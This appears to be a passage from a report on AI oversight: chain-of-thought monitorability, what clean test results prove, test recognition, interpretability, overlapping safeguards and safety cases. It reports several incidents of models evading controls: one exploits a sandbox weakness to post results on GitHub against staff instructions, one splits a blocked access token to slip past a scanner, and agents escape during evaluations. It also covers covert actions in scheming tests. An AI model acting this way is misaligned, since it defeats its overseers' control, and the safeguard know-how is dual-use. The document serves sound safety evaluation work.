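| The chain reflects the actual reasoning | It justifies an answer the model had already reached | Scores on several tests of faithfulness | Partial |
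| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak | The share of harmful behaviour it misses | Partial |
| The chain adds to what actions reveal | Actions alone are just as informative | Detection rates with and without the chain | Full |

The conditions build on one another, since a readable chain is of little use if it doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. Access to chains isn't enough for the first condition, because a looped model may still write a chain while doing the decisive work between tokens. Davies and Bearman therefore want qualified outsiders to check the architecture too.

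Evaluators need several methods to test the third condition. They can add a hint and see whether the chain mentions its influence. They can alter the chain and see whether the answer changes, as it should if the model is using the chain. They can reword the chain without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording may have been carrying hidden information.

By these standards, Astra has become less monitorable in several ways, though monitoring has not failed completely. It writes less, compresses its language more, sometimes omits what influenced an answer, and gives monitors less to detect. The fifth condition still holds, but by a smaller margin than with Sol.

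The audit's ratings are fairly coarse. "Partial" can mean a single test, a separate research paper or a summary in place of raw data. All three companies received full marks on the fifth condition, but they use different tasks and measures, so nobody can reliably compare their scores. Davies and Bearman chose the five disclosures from 21 candidates using scores they assigned themselves, and they describe borderline rankings as indicative.

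Outside access may be the hardest item to obtain. A competitor could use raw chains of thought to train its own model, and Anthropic says sharing details of its architecture carries a high risk of accidental leaks. Anthropic would still generally seek to share those details with evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment. Google DeepMind says it may provide raw chains when that is proportionate to a specific purpose. Limited access is feasible, since several developers shared raw chains on agreed terms in a METR pilot.

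Summaries aren't an adequate substitute for raw chains of thought. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks, so an outside monitor that relied on them would have had little to read.

### Proposals for keeping reasoning readable

Davies and Bearman hope that, with regular disclosure, a decline in monitorability will damage a company's reputation and each developer will be able to see whether its rivals are preserving monitorability. They don't prescribe particular tests, partly because developers might train their models to pass them. But they acknowledge that OpenAI released Astra despite reporting bad results and attracting a lot of criticism. Disclosure evidently doesn't guarantee that a company will give up a more capable model.

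Two proposals go further. Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, want developers to report the longest computation their models can do without readable intermediate steps, and to have outsiders verify the figure. Each developer would also publish a policy explaining which architectures could make models harder to monitor and how it weighs that against better performance.

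Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind think a developer that moves away from written reasoning should have to show that monitorability hasn't declined. They suggest preserving transparent architectures through voluntary commitments or possibly regulation, and checking training methods for anything that encourages opaque reasoning.

A limit on depth would be the easiest rule to check, since an inspector could calculate a model's depth from its architecture. It would rule out very long latent reasoning. But if Pachocki's figure is right, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra, even though Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning increased sharply. A better rule would combine the limit with a direct test of what the model can do when it has to answer immediately. Evaluators would have to keep making that test harder, because *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's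 no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that reliable measurements already need longer tasks.

Korbak and colleagues also warn against promising to keep the chain of thought unchanged whatever happens. Some kinds of training on the chain might make models reason more safely, and such a promise could prevent developers from using them. Shah and Dragan's approach is more flexible, because a developer could change its methods if it had evidence that monitors still worked.

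Watts and Sokol propose giving monitors a signal other than text. Separate modules for subjects such as virology would make dangerous knowledge removable and also let a monitor track which modules the model uses for each token. Use of the virology module alone might mean only that a student had asked about viruses. The monitor would look more closely if the model also used modules trained on deception and long-term planning. Reading this signal should take much less computation than having another model read every chain of thought, and the signal would still be available if the model stopped writing down its reasoning. But deception modules might also become active when a model was only judging whether a web page was honest, so the monitor would have to learn which combinations are unusual in harmless work.

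## How far can testing and inspection justify trust in a default?

As models' written reasoning becomes less informative for monitoring, developers have to rely more on tests and on tools that read a model's internal states. Both can provide good evidence that a safeguard works, but finding no problems usually supports a weaker conclusion than it appears to.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a developer puts an agent through $n$ independent trials and sees no dangerous action. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is given by

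$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the statistical rule of three gives the developer 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. At a million tasks a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure, or about 340 years of agent time if each trial lasts an hour.

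One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630, a smaller change than people might expect.

The trials also have to be independent. Test writers often start with a few scenarios and vary the names and details. If 3,000 trials come from 100 scenarios, and the agent behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, the developer has tested only 100 situations, and the limit is 3%. More trials also don't help when a test measures the wrong thing, as MiniMax found when its benchmarks missed a weakness in multi-hop reasoning.

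### How real use differs from a test

The rule of three applies only to tasks like those in the test. If 1% of real tasks are of a kind that nobody tested, 3,000 clean trials put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate for the other 99%. The untested tasks could all fail, so the upper bound for all tasks together is about 1.1%.

OpenAI found a gap of this kind in a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes behaviour during internal use that existing tests had missed. In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the task instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted the results on GitHub, so a test that stopped after half an hour would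 have recorded no failure.

In another case, a security scanner detected an access token, a kind of password for software, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when its program ran. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that checked actions one at a time.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole run. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be minor. However, a replay mainly tests whether a safeguard can catch problems its designers already know about.

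On 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since it restored access. These statements can both be true because the breach came from security evaluations that OpenAI's monitors didn't cover, and a clean record is evidence only about monitored activity.

People who attack a model create a different problem, because they don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a test with 3,000 random prompts has a 74% chance of missing it. But someone who finds that prompt can reuse it and share it. Developers therefore pay skilled people to attack their models, though the result depends on how hard those people try. Anthropic's bounty programme, for example, missed a universal jailbreak that other experts later found.

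### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave better in a test because it recognises the test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and had models judge which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test example as more test-like than a random example from real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human participants scored 0.92. Both models and people recognised tests more easily when the transcript showed an agent at work. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well be better at this.

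A model's ability to recognise tests matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that it did in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 on rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. Across 26 kinds of test that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3 often wrote in its chain of thought that it might be in a test. The researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer and that its absence made them more common, so they concluded that it might explain part of the improvement.

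The rule of three can allow for this. If a model recognises a share $r$ of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the remaining trials show how it acts when it believes a task is real. The limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

With $r$ at 90%, 3,000 clean trials count as only 300, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI said developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is sensible, but developers can count only the recognition that a model writes down or a probe detects. If they trained a model to stop mentioning tests, it might still recognise them silently, just as penalising incriminating thoughts can teach a model to leave them out of its written reasoning. More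 realistic tests carry less risk of this, although OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never match real use perfectly.

### Reading internal states

A test score depends on how the model chooses to act, and developers would like evidence that doesn't. A probe, like the one in Anthropic's classifiers, reads the model's activations, but its designers need labelled examples of whatever they want it to detect. Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. They are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once. For activations $a$, an autoencoder computes features $f$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{a}$:

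$$f = \max(0,\ W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second keeps most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is most active and guess what it stands for, such as flattery or a mistake in code. The guess can be wrong, and the features don't capture the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

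#### Do the tools work on other architectures?

Researchers developed most of these tools on transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three of them on Mamba, a state space model, and RWKV, a modern recurrent network. The first tool changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, and the second reads off the model's provisional prediction at each layer. The third is a probe, which the researchers tested by training models to give false answers under certain conditions and checking whether it could still recover the true ones. Most of the techniques worked. The recurrent models' fixed-size state made some of them more effective, because it gave the researchers another place to intervene.

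In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small transformer and a small Mamba model and found that most features in one had a similar feature in the other. The two models also copied repeated phrases by similar mechanisms. However, Mamba wrote information about a token into its state one position late, which could mislead a researcher who expected it to work like a transformer.

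Mixture-of-experts models can also be studied this way. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained sparse autoencoders on one, DeepSeek-R1, in 2025. But studying the inside of a single expert takes more text, because each expert processes only a small share of the tokens.

These results make sense because most of the tools read the vectors passed between layers, which all these designs have. Tools that read attention weights are less portable. In a layer with full attention, a researcher can see which earlier tokens a head drew on, whereas a linear-attention layer has already merged those tokens into one matrix. Looped transformers may also cause trouble, because a tool trained on vectors from the first pass could misread those from the fourth.

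#### A reason to keep an architecture?

Better inspection tools could be a good reason to keep the transformer if switching meant losing the ability to detect deception, but the experiments above suggest that a developer wouldn't lose all of that ability. Developers have to retrain probes and autoencoders for every new model anyway, so they mainly carry over the method and their experience with it, and both seem to transfer fairly well to a new architecture. Ferreira and colleagues' probe even worked on models that reasoned in vectors. But all these experiments used small models or tested simple behaviours, so a developer couldn't safely assume the same of a large hybrid.

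It is better to compare the evidence a developer could gather about each design. If a new architecture removes something investigators use, such as a readable chain of thought, that counts against it. If the only problem is that researchers would have to rewrite their software, keeping the old architecture for that reason is lock-in.

### Safeguards that fail together

No test or tool is perfect, so developers use several safeguards at once, an approach known as defence in depth. This helps less when the safeguards fail in the same cases.

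Take three layers that each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same action 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. Now let half of each layer's misses have a common cause, such as a model that shows no sign of its plan in its reasoning. In 5% of cases this cause defeats all three layers together. In the other 95%, each layer misses independently with some probability $q$, and its total must still come to 10%:

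$$0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, \quad \text{so} \quad q \approx 0.053$$

All three layers then miss

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501$$

This is about 5%, fifty times as much as with independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the figure at 5.0%. A cruder fourth layer that misses 30% of dangerous actions, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to 1.5%.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which alignment techniques share weaknesses. They looked at seven, including RLHF and training on AI feedback. The others are less familiar:

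- In weak-to-strong generalisation, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn the intended behaviour without copying the supervisor's mistakes.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.
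- Scientist AI is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger model on the combined result.

Dung and Mai judged each technique against seven conditions in which it might fail. "Yes" in the table means the technique is vulnerable to that condition.

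| Technique | High cost | Jumps in ability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Harmful narrow training | Judging as hard as doing | Unsafe generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
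| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

"Harmful narrow training" refers to experiments in which models that learned to write insecure code also began to behave badly in unrelated areas. "Unsafe generalisation" means a model behaves well in the situations it was trained on but not in new ones.

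The three techniques that fit most easily into existing training have almost the same weaknesses. The one difference is that RLHF doesn't depend on one AI judging another, so AIs can't collude to defeat it. Using all three therefore gives a developer much less protection than using three techniques with different weaknesses. Dung and Mai point to an experiment in which RLHF, fine-tuning on good answers, and training against attacks together failed to remove a planted fault that made a model misbehave whenever it saw a particular trigger.

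Dung and Mai think combining debate with representation engineering is promising, since unsafe generalisation is the only condition that clearly defeats both. But under each of the other conditions only one of the two still works, so there would be no backup if that one failed. Nobody has yet built debate into a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses in the table, but Dung and Mai expect both to sacrifice far more capability or require far more human labour than competing companies will accept. They suggest that publicly funded projects could develop such methods.

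The table summarises two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and it doesn't measure how correlated the techniques' failures are. Two techniques could both be vulnerable to deception but fail on different deceptive models. One entry also conflicts with the text, which says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. The broad conclusion about the three techniques that need few extra resources is more reliable than any single entry, because all three depend on a supervisor that can recognise good behaviour.

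#### Measuring the overlap

Developers can measure some of this overlap directly. Anthropic did, and found that its probe and its classifier shared fewer mistakes than two classifiers did. A routine check at OpenAI could also help. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that an AI reviewer in the company's monitoring cascade examines whatever the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the activity they pass. If the probes passed a million records and the reviewer found two real problems among the 50,000 sampled, the probes would have missed about 40 in total.

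The estimate includes only problems that the reviewer can recognise. If neither the probes nor the reviewer could detect some kind of deception, the check would miss it, however common it was. People would have to examine some of the records themselves, or plant attacks of known kinds, to find out whether the check has such gaps.

When most developers train their models by the same default method, a flaw in that method can appear in all their products at once. A business that uses one company's model to check another's may then get a less independent check than it expects.

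### What outside evaluators can see

A company has an interest in finding its own tests convincing, so independent evaluators can add a good deal. OpenAI's four outside evaluators are Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, depending on the assessment, OpenAI gives them unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and lets them talk to the staff responsible.

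Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert attempts by a model to work against its developers:

1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims describe clean results. These results justify much less trust if the fourth claim is false, because a model that could hide its reasoning might also have a clean record.

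Apollo will publish two reports, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can check. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can withhold a lot under these terms, but readers should at least be able to tell when something important is missing.

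If OpenAI chooses which training versions Apollo examines, instead of giving it a random sample, a clean result applies only to those versions, and readers have to trust that the others are similar. Outsiders with only published documents are in a much weaker position, as Davies and Bearman's audit of disclosures showed.

Sometimes an outsider checks a company's analysis instead of running new tests. OpenAI discovered that automated graders had access to models' chains of thought during some of its reinforcement learning. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had damaged monitorability. Anthropic had made the same mistake in some of its training. Both cases suggest evaluators should check how a company actually trained its model, because the people running the training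 may not know that something went wrong.

Published measurements can also be impossible to check. OpenAI wants the industry to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human abilities, and proposes basing them on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It has released figures for its own models, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still become much more capable.

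### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulators introduced the idea for nuclear power in 1965, and engineers now use it in fields such as aviation and healthcare. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to use a safety case to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

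A safety case needs an argument to show how the evidence supports its claims. A developer might claim that a training run won't harm outsiders, based on three smaller claims: the agents can't reach the internet, a monitor would notice if they did, and staff would stop them in time. Each needs its own evidence, such as attacks on the sandbox, planted misbehaviour for the monitor to catch, and emergency drills. The Hugging Face incident would have contradicted all three claims. A developer that had written them down beforehand might have noticed that nobody was monitoring the evaluations.

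#### OpenAI's proposal

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants.

The documentation would cover how developers train the model to behave well, how they contain it and how they monitor it. For instance, graders shouldn't see the chain of thought, and records of what agents do should go into storage that nobody can alter. If staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the training run should pause automatically.

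The proposal also sets out who checks the argument, as 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team looks for flaws and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer this report. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run it affects.

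According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had begun to use safety cases by November. It also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to customers.

#### Criticism from safety engineers

Six months before OpenAI's proposal, specialists in safety engineering and law at the University of York objected that AI researchers mostly use safety cases only to judge whether a finished model is safe to deploy (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). In other industries, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. An aircraft's safety, for example, depends on decisions that engineers make throughout its design, not only on how it performs in tests.

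OpenAI's proposal partly meets this objection, since it applies during training. But The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not internal or external deployment. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the developer has chosen the architecture and finished pretraining. Feakins and colleagues say managers should consider, before development, the risks of more capable designs with less readable reasoning. A safety case that starts with reinforcement learning can't prevent a company from choosing such a design.

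They also found arguments with missing steps. For example, one published template for AI safety cases goes straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence is enough. A few thousand failed attacks support that claim only if the attempts resemble what a capable attacker would do and the model was using its full ability. A good safety case should state these assumptions, because they are the weakest part of the argument from a clean test.

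Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which people fill in a safety case like a form to confirm a decision they have already made. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, has a similar worry and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. OpenAI's dissenting report is a reasonable precaution against paper safety, but its writer and the people with vetoes all work for the company that wants to finish the model. The external audits that Illinois will require may help, although an auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan without showing that the plan works.

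### Evidence or familiarity?

Developers can come to trust a default simply because they have used it for years without a disaster. Sandboxes are an example. OpenAI says its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox. The sandboxes had a good record partly because no model had made a sustained attempt to get out. When a more persistent model arrived, that record turned out to be poor evidence of how secure the sandboxes were.

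Developers have good commercial reasons to use RLHF, but those reasons aren't evidence that it would restrain a model capable of deceiving its supervisors. Developers have plenty of evidence from years of use about how RLHF affects rudeness and ordinary refusals, but much less about dangers that earlier models were too weak to pose.

Familiarity has some value because engineers know how a common method tends to break, while a new one may have undiscovered faults. But that knowledge comes from studying failures, so years of popularity add little to it if nobody has looked for them.

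OpenAI's monitors show how a safeguard can start to earn trust. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The article also reports that in September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began to review the alert three minutes later.

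The September result is better evidence, because OpenAI couldn't have adjusted its monitors to an incident that hadn't happened yet. But it is a single success, and a monitor that catches only half of such escapes would have had a 50% chance of catching this one. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a monitor would have to catch 59 independent escapes in a row before OpenAI could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of them. Real escapes should never be that common, so most of the 59 would have to be planted tests designed by someone outside the monitoring team.
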